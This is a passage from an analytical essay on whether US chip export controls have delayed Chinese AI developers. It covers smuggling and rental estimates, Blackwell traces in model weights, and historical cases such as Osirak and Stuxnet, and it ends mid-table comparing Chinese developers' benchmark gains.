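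A shortage of memory may limit Huawei's chip output more than a shortage of processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) in 2025, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. The firm's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. If so, the December 2024 restriction on memory may be limiting Huawei more than the older restrictions on chipmaking, and China could escape much of the shortage by making its own memory.

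Epoch AI (2026) argues that Huawei will not close the gap this decade even if it follows its plan and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing process by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's equivalent.

There is no reliable count of the chips China has now. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the likely sources of supply and gets about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (the processing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips). A separate calculation for ChinaTalk reaches the same total by estimating the processing power needed to train and run Chinese models.

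The match is less reassuring than it looks because the demand estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The minimum need is about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and the total is based on only 20 percent of the stock being in use at any time. If 40 percent were in use, the total would halve to 1.4 million. A country desperate for chips would presumably try not to leave four-fifths of them idle, so either the total is too high or China has trouble putting its chips to work.

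### How much do smuggling and renting make up?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results.

1. It collected alleged cases of diversion from indictments and news reports, discounted them for false claims and chips that never arrived, and scaled them up for undetected smuggling. This gave about 530,000.
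2. It multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one might sell, then added an allowance for chips that bypassed the market. This gave about 700,000.

Two cases make up most of the known diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Publicly known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on how much has gone undetected. Epoch AI thinks the known cases could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the total.

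Smuggling seems to respond quickly to changes in the rules. While the US government blocked H20 sales to China between April and July 2025, smugglers reportedly sold about 44,000 H100-equivalents there. Legal H20 imports before the ban totalled about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about 44,000 a quarter if sales began in January 2024. Smuggling may therefore have replaced most of the lost processing power, although some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban.

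Chinese companies have also been able to rent chips in other countries. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. Nobody has published the share that Chinese companies actually rent.

The table converts these quantities into time using the same assumptions as before, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. It also assumes that each source adds to training compute in proportion to its size.

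| Source | Amount | Progress gained |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents, on top of about 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources | 1.9 months |
| The same, at the ends of Epoch AI's interval | 290,000 or 1.6 million | 1.0 or 3.8 months |
| Renting from American cloud companies | 60 percent more compute | 2.1 months |
| The H200s in Hong Kong, if Beijing let them in | 600,000, on top of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million | 0.9 months |

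Smuggling and renting chips could together have given Chinese developers back about four months. Beijing may be giving up almost a month by refusing the H200s.

The November 2026 rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A seller now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips would exceed the limit. Either is far smaller than the cluster a developer needs to train a frontier model. Sellers must also find out who their customers' customers are, and a data centre's refusal to tell them counts as a warning sign.

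The Commerce Department claims its 2023 rules already covered some of this renting. But those rules were unclear on this, and in 2025 the department rescinded another rule that would have limited the renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and it requires licences for some shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It does not cover data centres inside the United States. If the new rule ended all renting, China would lose about two months, based on King's figure, but companies will probably move some of the work instead.

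### Has the shortage held up developers?

DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the new rental rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Companies that want more chips have a reason to complain, but they are unlikely to tell customers and investors about a weakness they don't have.

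A model that missed its planned release date for lack of chips would be better evidence. Press reports in 2025 described one possible case, in which DeepSeek postponed a model after trouble training it on Huawei chips. It isn't clear how much of that delay the controls caused. They were responsible if DeepSeek used Huawei chips because it couldn't get enough from Nvidia, but Chinese policy was at least partly responsible if DeepSeek used them to please Beijing.

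Huawei's chips seem to be a poor substitute for Nvidia's in training AI models. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded open models and found only one notable developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), that had disclosed training on Huawei chips. Others may have done so without disclosing it.

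A chip shortage may also lead a company to serve fewer users rather than release its models later. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, of which training takes only about 128,000 and running models for customers takes most of the rest. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns a large cluster of AI chips abroad, while American companies have been building data centres around the world. The controls could therefore reduce China's customers and revenue well before their effect appears in benchmark scores.

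#### Traces of Blackwell chips

Some leading Chinese developers have apparently been using chips that the controls are supposed to deny them. Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, studied the published weights of Chinese models. It found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China, in six models released since April 2026. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) lists two models from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group.

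The method uses the random numbers that fill a model's weights before training. Their arrangement depends on how many processing units the chip has. Hopper chips have 132 and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Training leaves a few of these random numbers almost unchanged, so researchers can try different starting values and chip types until they reproduce those few.

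Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash weights tested, 445 of them exactly, and that an H100 could not reproduce them. It adds that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The match identifies only the chip that set the starting values. A developer could have trained the model on a different chip, and the weights don't show where the chip was. Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies rent from data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia can sell Blackwells. There are also allegations of smuggling. In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and of using more in Thailand. The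 Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* cites an American official who believed that DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia.

If Blackwell chips were essential, the models that used them should be closer to the frontier. The evidence is mixed. On Epoch AI's trend line, Moonshot's lag fell from 7.6 months with Kimi K2.6 to 5.1 months with Kimi K3, its first model to show Blackwell traces. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also shows them, was 9.2 months behind, further than Zhipu's GLM-5.1 at 7.3 months. The latest Zhipu model that Unemployment Labs examined still had Hopper traces. The number of chips may matter more than their generation, but that number can't be reliably inferred from a model's weights.

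### Did the lag change when the rules did?

If the controls had a quick and strong effect, the lag should have grown after each tightening and shrunk after each relaxation. It didn't.

| Change in the rules | What the lag did next | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| First controls, October 2022 | Reached 14 months by May 2024 | Nvidia could sell near-equivalent chips until November 2023, and ChatGPT came out a month after the controls |
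| Tightening, October 2023 | Shrank after May 2024, with DeepSeek R1 close to the frontier in January 2025 | DeepSeek had H800s from before the tightening |
| H20 ban and reversal, 2025 | Was about seven months in November 2025 | Smuggling continued, and Beijing restricted imports |
| H200 permission, December 2025 | Averaged about six months from January to August 2026 | Few H200s had arrived |

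Chips are useful for years, so the fact that the lag in the table began to shrink about six months after Washington's ban on the A800 and H800 took effect does not necessarily mean that the ban failed. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that R1 builds on, with H800s, and released R1 only 14 months after the ban took effect. CSIS therefore attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the flawed 2022 rule. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought more than 10,000 A100s before any controls existed.

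Huawei had stockpiles too. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, illicitly made nearly three million dies for it in 2023 and 2024. McGuire suspects that many or even all of Huawei's 910-series chips came from TSMC, not Chinese factories. If so, China's own output has been lower than you would infer from Huawei's sales.

Because of these stockpiles, a rule may not affect new models for a year or two, and by then the US government has usually changed it again. The timing of the lag is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that the controls have slowed Chinese AI.

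DeepSeek's efficiency doesn't show that chips are unimportant. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report says that training took 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million to rent. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 10,000 H800s, which could have completed the run in 12 days. But it also estimates that they had 50,000 Hopper chips in total and servers worth $1.6 billion. DeepSeek needed the other chips to run experiments, cover failed attempts and serve customers.

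DeepSeek's new methods were real, and American researchers reproduced several of them. Many also suit chips with slow interconnects, so the controls may have pushed DeepSeek to invent methods that partly offset the controls' effects. CSIS notes that the savings were in line with the usual yearly improvement in AI methods. American companies could also adopt DeepSeek's methods, so the methods reduced China's delay more than its lag behind the United States.

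Distillation is harder to assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all complained that Chinese companies do it, and it could explain how developers with fewer chips have stayed within half a year of the frontier. If so, the lag is a poor measure of the chip controls' effect, because a follower that mostly copies will stay a similar distance behind even if its own research slows down.

### Chips, money or a late start?

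China might be behind for reasons unrelated to export controls. Its developers began building large language models in earnest only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe the controls and ChatGPT as two shocks a month apart. The two came so close together that their effects on the long lag of 2023 and early 2024 are almost impossible to separate. A late start explains that lag well. It explains the lag in 2026 less well because developers have had four years to catch up, though a follower that learns from the leader can stay a few months behind indefinitely.

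Chinese companies also invest much less in AI data centres. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. He thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't buy the chips to fill more data centres. If he is right, low investment is an effect of the controls and not a separate explanation.

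Smuggled chips can sell on the grey market for one and a half to two times the normal price, so at least some Chinese buyers have money and lack chips. But American companies would probably still spend more without the controls, because they have larger cloud businesses and easier access to investment, so the controls probably don't explain the whole sevenfold difference.

Since 2025, part of the shortage has been Beijing's choice. McGuire wrote that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing held that up too. It might still be bargaining for Blackwells, but it also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. For most of 2026, the main barrier to getting the H200 was in China, but Washington's rules remain the main barrier to the best chips, such as the B300, which has about 3.4 times the processing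 power of an H200.

### Why people disagree about whether the controls work

McGuire makes a strong case that the controls have kept China short of chips. China still can't make enough of them, its factories can't move past an older process because they can't buy the best equipment, and Huawei's output is falling further behind Nvidia's. King also concludes that the controls on buying chips mostly appear to work.

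Critics usually judge the controls by Chinese models, which have stayed close to the frontier. Chatham House points to DeepSeek's efficient methods, and CSIS says controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts. CSIS still supports the controls, provided that the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a good alternative to Nvidia. By the end of 2025 the United States had clearly failed to prevent large-scale smuggling. It has done better on Huawei, if McGuire and Epoch AI are right about Huawei's plans.

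Both sides can be right by their own measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the debate has no agreed definition of success, so people hail the controls one moment and condemn them the next. A large chip shortage can coexist with a short delay, because effective compute grows so quickly that even a tenfold cut in training compute corresponds to a delay of only about ten months.

### How many months might the controls have added?

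McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029, a gain of at least two to three years in chip production. If those chips were added to ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents and raised training compute in proportion, Chinese developers would gain about 3.2 months of AI progress.

A similar conversion gives a rough estimate of the delay so far. According to Epoch AI, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China had about 1.86 million, including smuggled chips. It is difficult to guess how many China would have had without controls. Before 2022, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China. The table uses several possible values for China's share of the world total, along with the usual growth rates. The last column adds King's 60 percent for rented compute.

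| China's share of world compute without controls | Delay, counting chips in China only | Delay after adding rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | None |
| 15% | 2.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 3.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 25% | 4.8 months | 2.7 months |

The estimated delays range from zero to well over half of the current lag. China's old share of Nvidia's revenue probably overstates the share it would have had without the controls, because American companies have since increased their spending enormously and might have outbid Chinese ones. Faster improvement in methods would also shorten every delay in the table. On the other hand, the calculation includes only raw processing power, so it omits the difficulty of training on Huawei chips and on smuggled chips that are scattered.

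The controls may also have lengthened the American lead by speeding up American developers, which would not delay Chinese ones. Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so some of the chips it couldn't sell to China probably went to American developers.

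## What happened when states tried to delay rivals before?

Governments have long used secrecy, air strikes, sabotage and embargoes to try to slow their rivals. Most of the well-documented cases involve nuclear weapons. Even decades later, serious estimates of the same delay can differ by years.

| Case | Estimated lead or delay | Basis of the estimate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949 | A lead of 49 months | Dates of the first tests | A Soviet bomb, and no lasting American dominance |
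| Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Anything from a speed-up to a 15-year delay | Rival accounts of what Iraq would have done | A larger, secret programme that the 1991 Gulf War interrupted |
| Stuxnet attack on Iran, about 2009–2010 | From nothing to five years or more | Officials' claims and inspectors' counts | A growing stock of enriched uranium |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | From a few months to "many years" | Intelligence assessments | Missing uranium, and another war in 2026 |
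| Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, about 1950–1994 | A lag of roughly seven years in one line of computers; the embargo's share is unknown | Dates of comparable machines | The Soviet Union never caught up in computing |

### Why didn't the nuclear monopoly last?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the 49 months in between, no other country could have retaliated against a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. This lead did not give the United States lasting control over its rivals, though few leads have looked more likely to do so.

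For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs. Even in 1948 it had fewer than 100, each with the explosive force of about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Mass production began only after 1950, when the monopoly had ended. The bombers that would have carried the bombs were slow compared with the new jet fighters, so it isn't clear how many would have reached their targets. American planners also expected the Soviet army to respond to an atomic attack by overrunning much of western Europe.

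Politics held the United States back too. President Truman did not want a preventive war, and voters would probably not have supported one. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States flew in food and coal instead of using its nuclear monopoly to force the roads open.

The United States tried to preserve its nuclear lead through secrecy, but spies inside the American project passed its plutonium bomb design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians, including David Holloway in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), have generally estimated that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. By that estimate, the American lead would have been 61 to 73 months without spying, which shortened it by between a fifth and a third. Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed years to find uranium and build reactors.

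The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Sam Roggeveen's Lowy Institute article *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the technology writer Dan Wang, who expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to be no easier to keep than the one on the atomic bomb, unless it is decisive immediately. Roggeveen adds that being first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, which would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference during the Cold War. In 1945 the United States was already fighting a country that could not retaliate. By 1948 it had a larger technical advantage but much less reason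 to use it.

### Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq down?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq, before it began operating. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later claimed that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued instead that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough that it had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and that inspections after the war prevented it from ever building one.

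In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq. His case depends mostly on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced if Israel had not attacked it. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms of plutonium, and a beginner's design probably needs more. The table divides 5 kilograms by various estimates of the reactor's annual output.

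| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

All these times apply only if nobody interfered, and Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, visited regularly. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used suspicious amounts of fuel, which France supplied and could have cut off.

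After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and put him to work on a secret programme. According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Inspectors did not monitor the new programme because they did not know it existed.

Tamsett replies that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. With the reactor gone, it had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, which proved extremely difficult. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) partly agrees. Using new Iraqi sources, she finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but also prompted it to start a secret weapons programme. Though grossly inefficient, that programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991.

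How close Iraq came to a bomb is uncertain. In 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Jafar expected a full plant and enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter points out that Iraqi scientists also hadn't finished designing a weapon, which they would have had to do whether it used plutonium or uranium. He concludes that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid. If so, Pollack's argument fails, because the raid didn't change whether Iraq had a bomb when the war started.

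Researchers also disagree about whether Iraq was already trying to build a bomb in 1981. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one, but the source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, whose reliability several insiders and a former inspector have challenged. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that there was no weapons programme before the attack, it is hard to say what the attack delayed. Iraq might have started a programme years later or never, in which case the attack brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

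The 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's nuclear programme for reasons unrelated to Israel's 1981 raid. Any delay the raid achieved would have been valuable mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait nine years later and lost, which Israel could not have known in 1981.

The Osirak strike is one of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 that Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examine in *Attacking the Atom*. They find that peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

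### How much time did Stuxnet cost Iran?

Stuxnet, a malicious computer program, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The journalist David Sanger, who reported that the United States and Israel were behind it, told Connecticut Public (2012) that the official internal estimate was a delay of 18 months to two years. Some outside experts told him that Iran had recovered fairly quickly. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that the attack might have delayed Iran by five years or more.

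Unlike in Iraq after 1981, outsiders could count Iran's centrifuges, because IAEA inspectors published quarterly figures for the number installed at Natanz and the uranium they produced. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used these figures to infer that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, compared with a peak of 8,692 installed. Up to 10 percent broke in a normal year, but losing 1,000 in a few months was unusual. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made parts.

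Iran produced significantly more enriched uranium during the same months. The attack may still have had an effect, because production might have increased even more without it. Iran also had to feed more uranium into the plant for each enriched kilogram it produced, which suggests that the remaining machines were running badly.

The 1,000 centrifuges were about 12 percent of those installed, or about 21 percent of those enriching uranium if Iran would otherwise have been using all of them. The direct loss from a year without them would therefore have been roughly 1.4 to 2.5 months of production. A delay of 18 months is possible only if the attack also held up the plant's expansion or did damage not included in these counts. A report quoted by Dawn concluded that Stuxnet had helped to slow the expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium.

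Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argues that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran. According to the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she reasons that the attack made Iran more careful about protecting its facilities, while the rest of the world relaxed because it believed the programme had suffered a major setback. Her evidence against a large setback is good, since the inspectors' figures show production rising each year. Her claim that Iran benefited overall is harder to support, because it requires guessing what foreign governments would have done if they had been more worried.

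According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, when Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme during negotiations. Nobody has shown that Stuxnet made that agreement more likely. Iran also may not have been building a bomb that Stuxnet could delay, since US intelligence agencies believe that it stopped working on a warhead in 2003.

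### The 2025 strikes on Iran

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including Natanz and the deeply buried plant at Fordow. Satellites photographed the damage within days. Most of the estimates below come from *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025).

| Who made the estimate | Length | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | "Maybe a few months" | The nuclear programme |
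| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Months | How soon Iran could resume enrichment |
| Pentagon, 2 July | One to two years | The nuclear programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Years | Rebuilding the three sites that the United States bombed |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

Some of these estimates are compatible, since Iran might restart a few centrifuges in months but need years to rebuild Fordow. However, the Defense Intelligence Agency and its parent department, the Pentagon, gave very different figures for the programme as a whole. A Pentagon spokesman said the delay was probably closer to two years but provided no evidence, according to The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says* (2025).

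The following year, Ynetnews' *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* gave a more useful comparison. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterwards, they estimated nine months to a year. That is an increase of three to nine months, well short of the Pentagon's claim.

The estimate was still nine months to a year in spring 2026, two months into another war with Iran. That campaign had concentrated on conventional military targets, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely reach. Iran still had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten bombs with further enrichment, and inspectors could not confirm where it was. Any delay could therefore be shorter than the agencies thought if Iran had a hidden plant, or longer because Israel had killed more than a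 dozen senior nuclear scientists, whose practical experience is hard to replace.

The strikes made it harder to tell which was true. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, so outsiders lost the kind of counts they had used to study Stuxnet. In November 2026, 17 months after the strikes that President Trump said had obliterated the programme, CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported that the two countries were considering another attack. It also reported Israeli concern about how quickly Iran was moving nuclear infrastructure underground.

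### Did the Cold War embargo hold back Soviet computers?

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. CoCom is the closest precedent for today's chip controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that CoCom delayed its targets' technological development without preventing them from acquiring the technology, but does not estimate how long the delay was.

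The lag is easier to estimate. IBM began delivering its System/360 computers in 1965, and the Soviet bloc began producing compatible machines roughly seven years later, in the early 1970s. But Soviet planners decided to copy the IBM design only in the late 1960s, and more than half of the lag had passed before work on the copies was properly under way.

The embargo must have had some effect, since Soviet organisations could otherwise have bought far more Western computers. It also forced Soviet factories to make components they might have imported. But the Soviet economy had problems that would have slowed its computer industry anyway. Factories earned rewards for meeting output targets, so managers had little reason to stop production and introduce a better model. Components were often unreliable, and users had few alternatives if a machine was bad.

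The Soviet car industry fell behind even with legal access to a good Western design. In the 1960s, the Soviet Union bought the design and equipment for a Fiat car, and it began production in 1970. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the factory was still making close relatives of the same car. Soviet computing would probably also have lagged without CoCom's export controls, but cars and computers are too different to infer by how much.

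China's AI companies compete hard with each other and release new models every few months, so the Soviet explanation doesn't fit them well. To isolate the effect of today's controls, researchers have to account for other causes, such as China's later start and lower investment.

### What applies to AI?

A delay of the same length matters more in AI than in these earlier cases, because AI changes much faster. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the current seven-month lag amounts to an almost fivefold difference in effective compute. When computing power doubled every two years, a difference that large took about four and a half years to develop. By the same conversion, the seven-year Soviet lag in computers corresponds to about eleven months in AI. A lead of a few months could therefore be technically comparable to the nuclear monopoly, but governments would have far less time to decide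 how to use it.

Software is also easier to copy than a bomb. A thief can run a stolen AI model on any suitable chips they have, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors after it stole bomb drawings.

Unlike uranium, chips lose their value quickly. The uranium that Iran hid in 2025 will be just as useful for a bomb in ten years. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a stock of chips large enough for today's largest run will supply a fifth of what is needed next year and 4 percent the year after. Hidden or stockpiled chips therefore undermine a restriction for only a year or two. For the same reason, destroying a data centre matters for less time than destroying a uranium stockpile would.

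A country that builds nuclear weapons second can still get most of what it wants, because a modest arsenal is often enough to deter an attack. The four-year Soviet delay stopped mattering much once the Soviet Union had enough bombs and ways to deliver them. AI may have no equivalent level at which a follower is safe. In that case, being a few months behind could remain a disadvantage indefinitely, though Wang would reply that the disadvantage must be decisive to justify talk of a race.

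How long a setback lasted in these cases depended heavily on whether the target could replace what it had lost. Iran had spare centrifuges and could make more, so it replaced 1,000 of them within months. Iraq could not build another Osirak, and France declined to rebuild it. That refusal forced Iraq to switch to enriching uranium, so the lasting part of the delay came as much from a supplier withholding technology as from the bombs. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, similarly argues that advanced countries rebuild faster, while those at an early stage may struggle to find suppliers or decide that rebuilding costs too much.

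China is advanced in AI, but it would need foreign suppliers to replace its best chips. An attack on a Chinese data centre would therefore delay China longer under strict export controls than under loose ones.

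## What evidence would show that a delay changed a rival's path?

Researchers' estimates of how long the Osirak raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program still differ by years, partly because some measure lost plutonium and others ask whether Iraq had a bomb when war came. Claims about delaying AI developers are just as hard to compare unless people separate four findings.

| Finding | What to look for | What would count against it |
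|---|---|---|
| The rival lost inputs | Fewer chips imported or rented, higher grey-market prices, lost staff or access to models | Smuggling, renting or domestic production filled the gap |
| Its projects slipped | Training runs that started late, postponed releases, cancelled experiments | The project was already late, or the developer moved the work elsewhere |
| Its capability arrived later than it otherwise would have | A fixed level of ability reached after the date in a credible counterfactual | Unaffected developers slowed down too, or the shortfall is within the normal error |
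| A decision or outcome changed | Dated records of a safety test, a treaty term or an order that depended on the extra time | The decision came before the delay, or nobody used the extra time |

The claim that a delay changed the outcome requires all four findings. If each finding has a 70 percent chance of being true given that the ones above it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24 percent.

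An act meant to delay a rival can matter even if it causes no delay. A developer might lose customers because of a chip shortage and still release its next model on time. Governments can also react to a delay that never happened, as Barzashka thinks they did after Stuxnet.

### Lost inputs and late projects

Sales and customs records cover only legal imports, so analysts also need estimates of smuggled, rented and domestic chips. Grey-market prices are a useful check. If they rise after a ban, buyers are short of chips; otherwise, buyers have probably found replacements or didn't want the chips much.

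The best evidence that a project slipped is a plan the developer wrote before the action meant to delay it. Plans are usually optimistic, so a comparison with the actual finish date should allow for the developer's usual delays. If its projects typically finish two months late and one finishes three months late under a restriction, the restriction probably accounts for about one month of the delay.

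The reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after trouble with Huawei chips would be much more useful with the original schedule attached.

### Comparing scores before and after a rule change

It is much harder to show that a capability arrived late, because analysts have to estimate the counterfactual date. One way to do this is an interrupted time series, which compares a trend before an event with the same trend afterwards. For a chip rule, an analyst would take these steps:

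1. Choose the rule, its effective date and the expected wait before it affects new models, all before looking at the scores. Stockpiles could make the wait a year or more.
2. Fit a line to the best Chinese scores from before that date.
3. Extend the line and measure how far later models fall below it.
4. Repeat the exercise for dates on which nothing happened. If the shortfalls are just as large, the rule probably didn't cause the original one.

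China's own scores are a better measure than its lag behind the United States, because the lag also changes when an American company speeds up. If Chinese scores would have risen by 14 points a year, a three-month delay puts them 3.5 points below that trend. A one-off delay shifts the trend line down, while slower growth in compute makes it less steep, so the analysis should allow for both.

Epoch AI used a similar test to find the 2024 speed-up at the frontier. It fitted two joined lines to 17 record scores and tried 5,000 possible dates for the join. In the best fit, progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, but the 90 percent interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI could therefore date a near doubling in the pace of progress only to a 17-month window. It also didn't test a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been gradual.

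Knowing the date of a chip rule helps when studying its effects. But a delay of a few months is a small change, and other events often happen at about the same time. For example, ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first chip controls.

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres offers a new chance to try this. Between late January and mid-July 2026, Chinese developers set six new national records on Epoch AI's index, about one a month. At that pace, they would not reach eight records under the new rule until mid-2027, and the US government may have changed the rules again by then.

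### Comparing Chinese developers with each other

Another design compares Chinese developers that lost access to foreign chips with those that kept it. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second. Events that help or hurt all the developers equally, such as a useful new paper, cancel out.

The Blackwell traces that Unemployment Labs found provide a rough way to sort developers. The table uses Epoch AI's scores from 2026.

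| Developer | Chip traces | Earlier model | Later model | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Blackwell | Kimi K2.6, April: 151.0 | Kimi K3, July: 157.3 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek | Blackwell | V4 Pro, April: 149.2 | Updated V4 Pro, August: 155.2 | 1.6 |
| MiniMax | Blackwell | M2.7, March: 146.0 | M3, June: 147.8 | 0.7 |
| Zhipu | Hopper | GLM-5.1, April: 150.9 | GLM-5.2, June: 152.0 | 0.5 |

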